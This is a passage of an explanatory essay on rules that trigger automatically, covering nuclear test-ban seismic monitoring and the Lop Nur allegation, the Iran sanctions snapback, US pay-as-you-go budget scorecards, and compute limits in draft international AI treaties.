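The Strategy rule would probably have passed both kinds of check. It was a single sentence that every trader could read before buying, and a program can easily compare the date of a sale with a deadline. But no one had written down what should happen if news of the sale came a day after the sale itself.

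## Monitoring the nuclear test ban

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The treaty that bans nuclear tests sets no deadline for evidence, so the delay of more than five years did not rule the accusation out, whereas Polymarket refused to count evidence that came one day late. But the treaty is not yet in force, and nobody has the legal power to settle such a dispute. For now, a data centre turns signals from a worldwide network of sensors into lists of events, and governments draw their own conclusions from the lists.

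### The treaty and its legal status

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small. A 1963 treaty had banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Rombach (2026) writes in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* that mutual distrust and allegations of cheating kept the 1974 agreement out of force until 1990. A total ban avoids disputes over whether an explosion exceeded the limit, but it requires monitors to detect very small ones.

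The ban takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear capabilities have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In the meantime, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the monitoring network. CTBTO (2026) counted 187 signatures and 178 ratifications in February. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported in August that Tonga had also ratified.

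The Vienna Convention, which codifies the general law of treaties, bars states from undermining the purpose of a treaty they have signed, even before it enters into force. Since India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, only North Korea has openly tested them, six times between 2006 and 2017. The United States has observed its own testing moratorium since 1992. According to Rombach, a clause in the moratorium would let the country resume testing if another state tests. An American finding that China has tested could therefore help to justify an American test.

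### How a tremor becomes an event on a list

The network has 307 working facilities out of a planned 337. Some record sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, the most direct evidence of a nuclear explosion. Most of the daily work involves seismic signals, which would normally be the first sign of an underground test.

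According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, after signals reach Vienna, a program first examines the data from each station separately. In the standard test, which Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the program compares the average strength of the signal over a short window with the average over a long one, and records an arrival when the ratio passes a threshold. Because the test ignores the shape of the signal, it works for many kinds of source, but it can miss a faint signal with a distinctive shape.

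A second program works out which arrivals at different stations came from the same source, and where and when the event happened. More than 100 earthquakes occur on a typical day, so signals from different events often overlap. Still without human involvement, the program produces a first list of events within an hour, a second within four hours and a third within six, as more stations supply data and slower sound waves reach the sensors.

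Analysts then check every event on the third list. They discard false events, separate those that the program has merged, and search the recordings for any it missed. *Preliminary Analysis of the International Data Centre Pipeline* (Gauthier, 2009) covers 26 days in October 2002, when the programs proposed 3,758 events and analysts rejected 2,052 of them, or 55 per cent. Analysts also added 240 events, which made up 12 per cent of the final list. The proportions seem to have changed little since. The CTBTO says analysts cut the list by about half, and *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre* (Ali and Alamneh) reports that they add about 17 per cent of events, most of them below magnitude 4.

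Some of those additions now start as suggestions from NET-VISA, a program that estimates how likely it is that a set of signals came from a real event. All the analysts have used it since 2018. Its developers gave a missed event ten times the weight of a false one when choosing how much past data the program should learn from, which makes sense when a person checks every suggestion. By 2019 the program was updating many of its settings each week from the previous 60 days of analysts' decisions. This keeps it up to date as stations change, but if what analysts accept gradually changed, the program's suggestions could drift too.

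Another worry was that a program trained mostly on earthquakes would discount an explosion in a place where earthquakes are rare. When the developers ran it on data from 2013, the penalty for the unusual location of North Korea's test that year was less than 2 per cent of the test's score.

Analysts list the events they accept in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which contains between 34,000 and 39,000 events in most years. According to Gauthier, an event qualifies only if at least three of the network's primary seismic stations recorded usable first-arriving waves. The bulletin therefore omits even a suspicious signal if only one station detected it.

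### What automatic screening removes

Another program then looks for events that were clearly natural or otherwise irrelevant to the treaty. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, sets out its rules. The simplest criterion is depth. Nobody can drill far enough to explode a bomb tens of kilometres underground, so an event at that depth must be natural.

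The next criterion compares body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves. When an explosion and an earthquake produce body waves of the same strength, the explosion usually produces weaker surface waves. The program therefore screens out an event if its surface waves are strong enough, relative to its body waves, to indicate an earthquake. For events at sea, it also uses underwater sound.

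Another criterion compared two kinds of body wave at nearby stations. An explosion pushes rock outwards and mainly produces compressional waves, or P-waves, while an earthquake slides rock along a fault and mainly produces shear waves, or S-waves. Recordings of North Korea's first test, in 2006, and of an earlier earthquake in the same region show the difference. But the treaty's technical working group decided at its 49th session not to use this comparison, because it made the program more likely to screen out a real explosion. The program still calculates and stores the score. The CTBTO's public description still lists the comparison among the criteria, so someone who relied on it would be wrong about which events the program removes.

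| Result | What it means | Share of reviewed events |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | Body-wave magnitude below 3.5 | 35% |
| Insufficient data | The program could not calculate any criterion | 19% |
| Screened out | At least one criterion indicates an irrelevant event | 32% |
| Not screened out | No calculated criterion does so | 14% |

Screening removes only 32 per cent of the reviewed events. The rest stay in the screened bulletin, about four-fifths of them because they were too small or too poorly recorded to test. An event is never removed for lack of information. This is the right default because the program might otherwise hide a nuclear test, but it makes the bulletin a poor list of suspected nuclear tests. In 2024 about 5,000 events, or nearly 14 a day, were tested but not screened out. No state has declared a nuclear test since 2017, so a system that treated each of those events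 as a violation would have produced thousands of false alarms.

Governments seem to make little use of the screened list. Villagrán and colleagues count only 15 subscriptions to it, compared with 117 to the reviewed bulletin. They consider screening very important for verification, but note that the data centre's training courses for national experts leave it out.

### Who decides that a state has tested

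The CTBTO doesn't accuse states of violating the treaty. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, points out that the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement about any event to the member states and has no provision for calculating an explosion's yield, the energy it releases. States can use their own satellites, seismic stations and intelligence as well as the network's data. Two governments with the same recording can therefore reach different conclusions, and neither has to accept the other's.

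Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects another of violating it could ask that state for an explanation, directly or through the organisation. It could also request an on-site inspection. Under Article IV, the Executive Council, made up of 51 member states, would have 96 hours to decide on the request. An inspection would need at least 30 votes in favour, so an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. The inspectors would look for evidence of a nuclear explosion in an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across. They would report what they found, and the states would again decide what it meant.

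Council members would judge allies and rivals, so they would have a stake in the outcome, as UMA's voters do when they have bet on a question. Requiring 30 votes protects a state from frivolous inspections, but it also lets a state with enough allies avoid justified ones.

None of this is available yet, though the organisation is practising. In an interview Kommersant published in November, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, discussed a field exercise in Namibia involving about 250 experts from more than 60 countries.

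### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The treaty forbids any nuclear explosion but does not define one. The definition matters because countries with nuclear weapons still experiment on the materials used in those weapons. In a chain reaction, every atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the material is subcritical and the reaction dies out. If each causes more than one, the material is supercritical and the reaction grows.

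Under the "zero-yield" reading, the treaty bans any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, even if it releases less energy than the chemical explosive that started it. Subcritical experiments remain legal. The United States has long advocated this reading and runs subcritical experiments in tunnels in Nevada. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) describes them as explosions of small quantities of weapons-grade plutonium that do not start a chain reaction.

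Analysts disagree about whether everyone accepts the zero-yield reading. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that all the negotiating parties understood the ban this way. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, write that there is no agreed definition and that zero yield is more a political distinction than a technical one. They argue that the exact line between a subcritical mass and a self-sustaining reaction is hard to define, and that governments chose to leave it undefined. Both accounts may be accurate, since negotiators can share an understanding without writing it down, but 30 years later no text contradicts a government that rejects that understanding.

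The doubts about actual practice first concerned Russia. In 2019 the head of an American intelligence agency said Russia had "probably" conducted low-yield tests, and later American compliance reports have repeated the concern. Russia denies testing. If the Americans are right, Russia may be secretly breaking a rule it accepts, or it may think a tiny yield is allowed. Outsiders cannot tell which from seismic data.

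The network cannot enforce zero yield. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) states that it can detect test explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It would be hard to tell a legal experiment from one that went slightly supercritical using seismic stations hundreds of kilometres away. A state that fears only detection by the network therefore has some room above the written limit of zero, much as a British driver has some room between a 30 mph limit and 35 mph.

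Rodgers and Bermudez want the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to negotiate a definition and visit one another's test sites. If the United States is determined to test, they would prefer an agreement that allows small, monitored explosions, perhaps below 500 tons, to a return to secret and escalating tests. Such an agreement would bring the rule closer to what the network can detect, but it would also revive the arguments over measurement that held up the 1974 treaty. It would permit useful weapons work too. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report which found that tests of between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help a state pursue improved warhead designs.

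### The allegation about Lop Nur

China conducted its 45 acknowledged nuclear tests at Lop Nur, in the north-west of the country, the last of them in 1996. In 2019 the US State Department said China had probably carried out "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but did not conclude that it had broken its obligations. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle it.

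In a statement the same day, Floyd said the network had not detected any event on the date of the alleged test "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed that finding. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. On 11 February its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's statement in China's defence, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

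On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He declined to tell NPR whether the government had other intelligence to support this. The CTBTO then reported in its second statement that there had been two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

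Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation mentioned the events only after 11 days, but its two statements are compatible. In the first, it answered a question about tests in the hundreds of tonnes and reported nothing that looked like one. In the second, it described what its instruments had recorded at a particular minute. The network can pick up signals from explosions much smaller than 500 tonnes, but below that level it cannot reliably identify them. Li Song wrongly treated the first statement as evidence that no test took place.

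Independent seismologists were also cautious. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But NORSAR noted that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when there is only one good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The CTBTO stopped using this comparison to screen events, and a reading from one station is weak evidence either way.

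The automated procedure would probably never have flagged these events. Their magnitude of 2.75 is below the 3.5 at which screening begins, and a signal usable at only one station cannot enter the reviewed bulletin. According to Kitov, the only reviewed event in the region that day came more than an hour later, with a magnitude of 3.9. It was almost certainly the earthquake that Rodgers and Bermudez dismissed as too far from the test site to matter. The weakest of ten Lop Nur tests between 1990 and 1996 had a magnitude of 4.9, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so the ground movement in 2020 was roughly 140 times smaller than in that test.

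Kitov tried a more sensitive method, which compares new recordings with the waveforms of known past events instead of measuring only their strength. In earlier studies it had found 50 to 70 per cent more events that met the official criteria than the bulletin listed. Kitov did not have the exact time of the alleged test, so he reprocessed three days of data from a wide area around Lop Nur. The method produced 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. GMT, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst had reviewed them, and the results do not identify a nuclear test.

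Other kinds of evidence did not show whether the alleged test took place. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They add that China could have used another part of the site, or left no trace visible from above. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material from the event.

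### How a cavity muffles an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, the device sits in close contact with rock, so much of the shock passes into the ground. If the device explodes in the middle of a large chamber, the pressure spreads over the walls and the seismic signal is much weaker. Both superpowers tested this during the Cold War. Kitov reports that a Soviet explosion in a cavity at Azgir escaped seismic detection outside the country, and estimates that a chamber about 20 metres in radius could hide a test of around 1 kiloton.

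How much muffling to assume is the main uncertainty about Lop Nur. Estimates of the 2020 event, taken as an ordinary explosion in contact with rock, range from 3 to 15 tonnes by NORSAR's analysis to about 10 tons by the State Department's. For a 10-ton signal, the actual yield would be:

| Where the explosion takes place | Reduction in apparent yield | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|
| In contact with rock | none | 10 tons |
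| In a long, tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tons |
| In a large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tons |
| In a large cavity in salt | up to 70 times | up to 700 tons |

The first reduction comes from Kitov and the others from the National Academies' report. Sources disagree about the geology. Rodgers and Bermudez think the area's salt lake makes it suitable for decoupling, while Liang writes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock. Kitov warns that radioactive vapour may escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismic stations missed.

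Rombach argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted experiments are smaller. But that yield was reached by multiplying a smaller estimate on the assumption that China decoupled the explosion, which is part of what the United States has to prove. The calculation also doesn't apply if the signal came from a small earthquake.

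Rombach suggests that the first of the two events, which were 12 seconds apart, was the explosion and the second was the collapse of the cavity. That would fit Yeaw's claim of a single explosion. However, the cavity would have collapsed at the site of the explosion, and the CTBTO's approximate coordinates put the two events about 59 kilometres apart. The locations of such weak signals may be wrong by more than that, so the coordinates neither support nor refute the idea. Osugi estimates that the coordinates are also more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Even with the treaty in force, a single inspection could not have covered both points.

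Rombach concluded in August that the evidence remained inconclusive, but that China's failure to offer a convincing alternative explanation made the accusation more serious. The second point is open to question, since a country may have no explanation for a tremor that its own scientists never noticed. A better reason for suspicion is that China refused an earlier American invitation to observe activities in Nevada, though Russia refused too. According to UNITED24 Media, The Washington Post reported in March that American intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very small tests. The agencies may have evidence that would settle the matter, but other governments can't assess it without seeing it.

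American officials have since treated the matter as decided. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of decoupled tests. NNSA (2026) described these as the type of test that the United States had determined China conducted in 2020. Researchers recorded ground movement, sound, electromagnetic signals and the spread of tracer materials. Because they know exactly what exploded and where, their recordings are a much better reference for detection software than the disputed signal from Kazakhstan.

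The agency ran similar experiments between 2021 and 2023. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that these may explain why American officials spoke much more firmly in 2026 than in earlier reports. If so, a faint signal from 2020 became an alleged violation because analysts had learned to read it differently, though neither the treaty nor the recording had changed.

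## Sanctions and budget cuts that take effect unless someone stops them

Some legal clauses impose a penalty on a certain date unless people agree in time to prevent it. They work without any machine to detect violations or impose the penalty, whereas the nuclear test ban has sensors all over the world but no automatic penalty. Diplomats and legislators write such clauses when they expect it to be hard to agree on a punishment once somebody deserves one. The UN Security Council adopted such a clause for Iran, and the US Congress imposed one on itself.

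### How the snapback reverses the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The UN's earlier sanctions would end once inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken certain first steps. The resolution also included a way to restore them, known as the snapback.

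The process starts when a "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Council of an issue it believes is "significant non-performance" of commitments under the deal. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The notifying state can stop the process earlier by reporting that the parties have resolved the issue.

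A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. This veto normally protects countries that a permanent member supports. Russia or China, for example, could block new sanctions on Iran. But under Resolution 2231 the vote is on continuing sanctions relief, so one permanent member can restore the sanctions with a veto, even if the other 14 members want to keep them lifted. As the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains, that member could introduce the resolution itself and then veto it.

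The trigger is one government's stated belief. The resolution does not define "significant" or attach a number to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitors Iran's programme, but a state can notify the Council without a finding from the agency. The main deterrent to a groundless notification was Iran's declaration that it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments. This gave governments good reason to hold back only if they wanted the deal to survive.

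### A notification from a state that had left

On 8 May 2018 the Trump administration announced that the United States would stop carrying out its side of the Iran nuclear deal and reimpose its own sanctions. In August 2020 it notified the UN Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. The dispute that followed was mainly over whether the United States was still a "participant" in the deal.

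In *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, Craft (2020), then the American ambassador to the UN, set out the American case. Resolution 2231 names the United States among the "JCPOA participants", and its next paragraph gives the right of notification to any "JCPOA participant State". The Council could have limited that right to states that were currently taking part or keeping their commitments, but it did not. It had evidently thought about who should qualify, because it added the word "State", which excludes the European Union. Craft also distinguished the deal from the resolution, arguing that the deal was a non-binding political arrangement, so leaving it broke no international law, and that no government can alter a Council resolution by changing its own policy.

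Most Council members held that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant in it, even if it was still on the list of participants. Some also argued that a state cannot claim a legal right while violating the obligations attached to it. Craft answered that Iran still benefited from the resolution despite repeatedly breaking its limits on arms transfers.

Craft had a good case on the wording alone, but her opponents had the better argument about purpose, much as Fuller did with his military truck. A procedure for complaints among the parties to a deal makes little sense when used by a government that has left the deal and wants it to fail. No court ruled on the question. The Council's president declined to put forward the required draft, and when the 30 days ran out, the United States announced that the sanctions had returned, while nearly every other government carried on as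 before. The Biden administration withdrew the notification in February 2021.

### The European notification

France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the same procedure on 28 August 2025. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, ten years after the deal's official adoption day. If the 30 days had not ended by then, restoring the old sanctions would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

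France, Germany and the United Kingdom (E3, 2025) wrote that each was acting individually as a participant state. In a joint statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office, they said Iran held more than nine "significant quantities" of highly enriched uranium with no civilian justification. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. Inspectors could not account for the stockpile and had no access to important sites. Iran had suspended cooperation with them after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June.

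This time the Council followed the procedure. According to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that tracks the Council's work, no member had proposed a draft within ten days, so South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced one on 8 September. It did not schedule a vote immediately because talks on an interim deal were continuing. The resolution failed on 19 September. A week later the Council voted on a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto. The three governments and their supporters hold that the sanctions returned on 28 September.

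In a letter, Iran argued that the three countries had chronically failed to comply with the deal and therefore had no legal standing to invoke the snapback. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) added that the notification violated the deal's own dispute mechanism, under which the parties first try to settle a complaint among themselves. Russia's ambassador had praised the resolution's reliable filters for resolving disagreements when the Council adopted it in 2015, and by Iran's account the Europeans had bypassed them. Russia and China sided with Iran. RFE/RL (2025) reports that a Russian envoy told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback".

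The Europeans replied that they had activated the dispute mechanism on 14 January 2020. According to a UN Security Council chronology (2025), they pointed out that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this the same day. Iran disputes their account. Resolution 2231 helps the Europeans' case because it only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's procedures and does not require them to do so before notifying the Council.

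The Europeans were in a more awkward position on standing because in 2020 they had rejected Craft's reading, under which a listed state keeps its right whatever it does. That reading would have protected them completely. They could still point out that Iran accused them of breaking the deal, while the United States had announced that it was leaving. This difference makes the European notification legally stronger than the American one, though the text contains no test of standing and names nobody to apply one.

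| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who notified the Council | United States | France, Germany, United Kingdom |
| Main objection | It had left the deal | They had broken the deal and skipped its dispute procedure |
| Council president | Took no action | Introduced the required draft |
| Outcome | Almost no other state accepted that sanctions had returned | Most Council members accepted it; Iran, Russia and China did not |

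The resolution's wording was the same in 2020 and 2025. In 2020 the other members stopped the process by acting as if they had never received the notification, although the resolution doesn't provide for such a check. Russia and China tried to do the same in 2025 but had much less support.

### Sanctions without monitors

Each side's view of what happened in October 2025 follows from its view of the August notification. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Russia told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear issue had left the agenda. But under the resolution's own terms, it does not expire if the old sanctions have already come back, so if the snapback was valid, those sanctions have no end date.

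The sanctions returned without a successful vote, but administering them requires one. A sanctions committee and a panel of independent experts were supposed to return with them. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that Council members, who must agree on the experts by consensus, had appointed none after a year. On 17 September 2026 the Council voted on whether to extend the panel's mandate, with eleven members in favour and two abstaining. The veto power had protected the sanctions during the snapback, but Russia and China now used it to block the extension and prevent the panel from monitoring Iran.

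The committee has no fixed term, so Russia and China could not end it in the same way. They argue that it does not legally exist. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* quotes a joint statement from March in which they said the Council could not re-establish it. In June they opposed holding a meeting about its work and lost the procedural vote 11 to 2. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by August the dispute had also kept the Council from agreeing on who would lead its committees for 2026.

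Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst in Washington, told RFE/RL in September 2025 that he would judge the snapback by whether the Americans and Europeans recreated the panel of experts. They have not, so by that test it has failed so far. The British ambassador nonetheless told the UN General Assembly that the sanctions remain fully in force and bind every member state, according to Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States wants a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions and is pushing for one.

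Britain currently regards shipping missile parts to Iran as a breach of UN sanctions, while Russia denies that those sanctions are in force. Ethereum's users split in a similar way after the hack of The DAO, but each side could keep its own ledger, whereas governments that disagree about Iran still have to share one Security Council.

### The pay-as-you-go scorecard

Iran had no vote on whether the sanctions returned, whereas the US Congress can cancel the automatic budget cuts meant to restrain it. Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, new laws on taxes and mandatory spending must not, taken together, increase the deficit. Mandatory spending covers programmes that continue without a yearly vote, such as Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people.

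The White House's Office of Management and Budget records each law's estimated budgetary effect on two scorecards, one covering five years and the other ten, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). Each scorecard shows a yearly average. If a session's laws add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, the office enters $2 billion a year on the first scorecard and $4 billion a year on the second. Balances carry over from one session of Congress to the next.

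After each annual session, the office checks each scorecard's entry for the current budget year. If either shows a net increase in the deficit, the president must order cuts large enough to offset it. If both do, the cuts must offset the larger increase. These cuts, called sequestration, apply across the board to every programme the act does not exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* notes that Social Security pensions and Medicaid health care are exempt, and that cuts to Medicare cannot exceed 4 per cent.

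No president has ever had to issue such an order. Between 2010 and 2025 Congress kept about $12.1 trillion off the five-year scorecard and $17.1 trillion off the ten-year one. (The sums overlap because both scorecards record the same laws.) On the ten-year scorecard, about $2.4 trillion of this came from exemptions in the original act, mostly for emergencies such as the pandemic relief of March 2020. Another $7.8 trillion came from clauses in later laws that barred the budget office from recording those laws' effects. The largest was in a January 2013 tax law that added $3.9 trillion to projected deficits. In December 2017 Congress excluded a $1.5 trillion tax cut through a separate law enacted the same day.

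The remaining $6.8 trillion did reach the ten-year scorecard, and Congress then erased it. Five laws have reset the balances:

| Law enacted | Erased from five-year scorecard | Erased from ten-year scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | −$1.7 billion | −$55.2 billion |
| August 2019 | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| December 2020 | $19.5 billion | $39.9 billion |
| December 2024 | $2,208.6 billion | $2,415.6 billion |
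| November 2025 | $2,645.6 billion | $4,440.2 billion |

The negative figures for 2018 are savings, which Congress could otherwise have used to offset later spending.

The reset of November 2025 came after Congress had passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a very large package of tax cuts and spending changes, earlier that year. Dividing $2,645.6 billion by five gives a debit of $529 billion for the first year. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimates that this would have led to cuts of up to $200 billion, well under half of the debit. The exemptions explain the difference, and the Congressional Budget Office (2025) had calculated in August that the required cuts would far exceed the money available in the programmes subject to them.

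Congress put the reset into the spending law that ended that autumn's government shutdown. The clause provided that the balances "shall be zero" when the session ended, before the budget office had to do its calculations. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) therefore found no debit on either scorecard and no need for an order. The office's running scorecards in June still showed zero balances from earlier sessions.

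### Who has to agree to stop the penalty

Iran's supporters needed nine votes in the Security Council to keep sanctions off in 2025, along with the consent of every permanent member, including two of the three countries that had complained. Congress needed only to pass another law to prevent the budget cuts, and it could add the necessary clause to a bill that members urgently wanted for other reasons. Unlike Schelling's driver, who cannot swerve after throwing away the steering wheel, Congress can always change the law that binds it, just as AI companies can rewrite safety commitments they made to themselves.

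Neither mechanism settled matters, but for different reasons. Governments disagreed about whether a valid notification had triggered the snapback. Nobody in Washington needed to dispute the trigger for budget cuts, because Congress changed the number that would have met it. The threshold is still zero, and the act's stated purpose is still budget neutrality, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (2026). Congress made these changes in published laws, so a researcher can add up the sums, but someone who read only the 2010 act would not know that laws adding trillions to the deficit carry no penalty.

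A defender of the act could say that it has deterred lawmakers from introducing some expensive bills, and that the need for a reset gives the minority party something to bargain with. The scorecards record only laws that passed, so they cannot be used to confirm or rule out the first effect. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether the act works and whether to revise, replace or repeal it.

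The severity of the penalty is part of the problem. Cuts of $200 billion in a year would hurt hospitals, farmers and others who had no say in the laws that caused them, and few members of Congress want to defend that to voters. Congress might be more willing to let a milder penalty take effect, but the evidence for this is limited, since in 2019 it also wiped out a balance of less than $8 billion.

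## Limits on AI development that must change as the technology does

Congress left its budget threshold at zero but erased the figures that would have crossed it. A limit on the computing power used to develop AI could stop working even if nobody changed the limit or the figures, because researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less computing power. No international limit of this kind is in force. Several groups have drafted one, mainly because they fear that companies will build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them.

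### Why the drafts count operations

The drafters want to prevent dangerous AI systems, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it. Waiting until after training is risky because people can copy a finished model like any other file. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, enforcing a treaty would require monitoring every small cluster of chips that could run the model.

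So the drafts use a proxy, the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs in training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at Barnett's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, explain the choice in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They would rather limit capability itself, but operations are fairly easy to define and measure, and much of the recent progress in AI came from using more of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the leading edge in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ (three trillion trillion) operations to train.

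Monitoring would start in the chip factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre that its owner has declared. There they would use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

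Limits based on training computation leave gaps. Many models give better answers when they spend more computation on each question after training, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing legal thresholds attaches any duty to this later computation. Developers can also adapt an existing model, typically using less than 1 per cent of the computation used in its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". MIRI's draft partly addresses the adaptation gap with a separate, lower cap on further training of existing models.

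### A cap that loosens by itself

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today, and a treaty bans runs of that size or larger. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same capability to a third each year, training a dangerous model will take 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years. The cap will be 3 times too high after one year, 9 times after two, and 27 times after three. In general, if the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed cap is *g*ᵗ times too high after *t* years.

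The factor of three is only an illustration, though it has some support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates from language models, image recognition and the price of running models that work out at 2.5 to 3.2 times a year. Other estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 tests of AI ability and arrived at about six, with a range from no improvement to fifty. In February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of about ten in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly developers find ways to match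 an existing model's ability with less computing power.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | A fixed cap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative rate | 3 times | 27 times too high |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 216 times too high |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1,000 times too high |
| Epoch AI, 80 per cent range | 2 to 50 times | 8 to 125,000 times too high |
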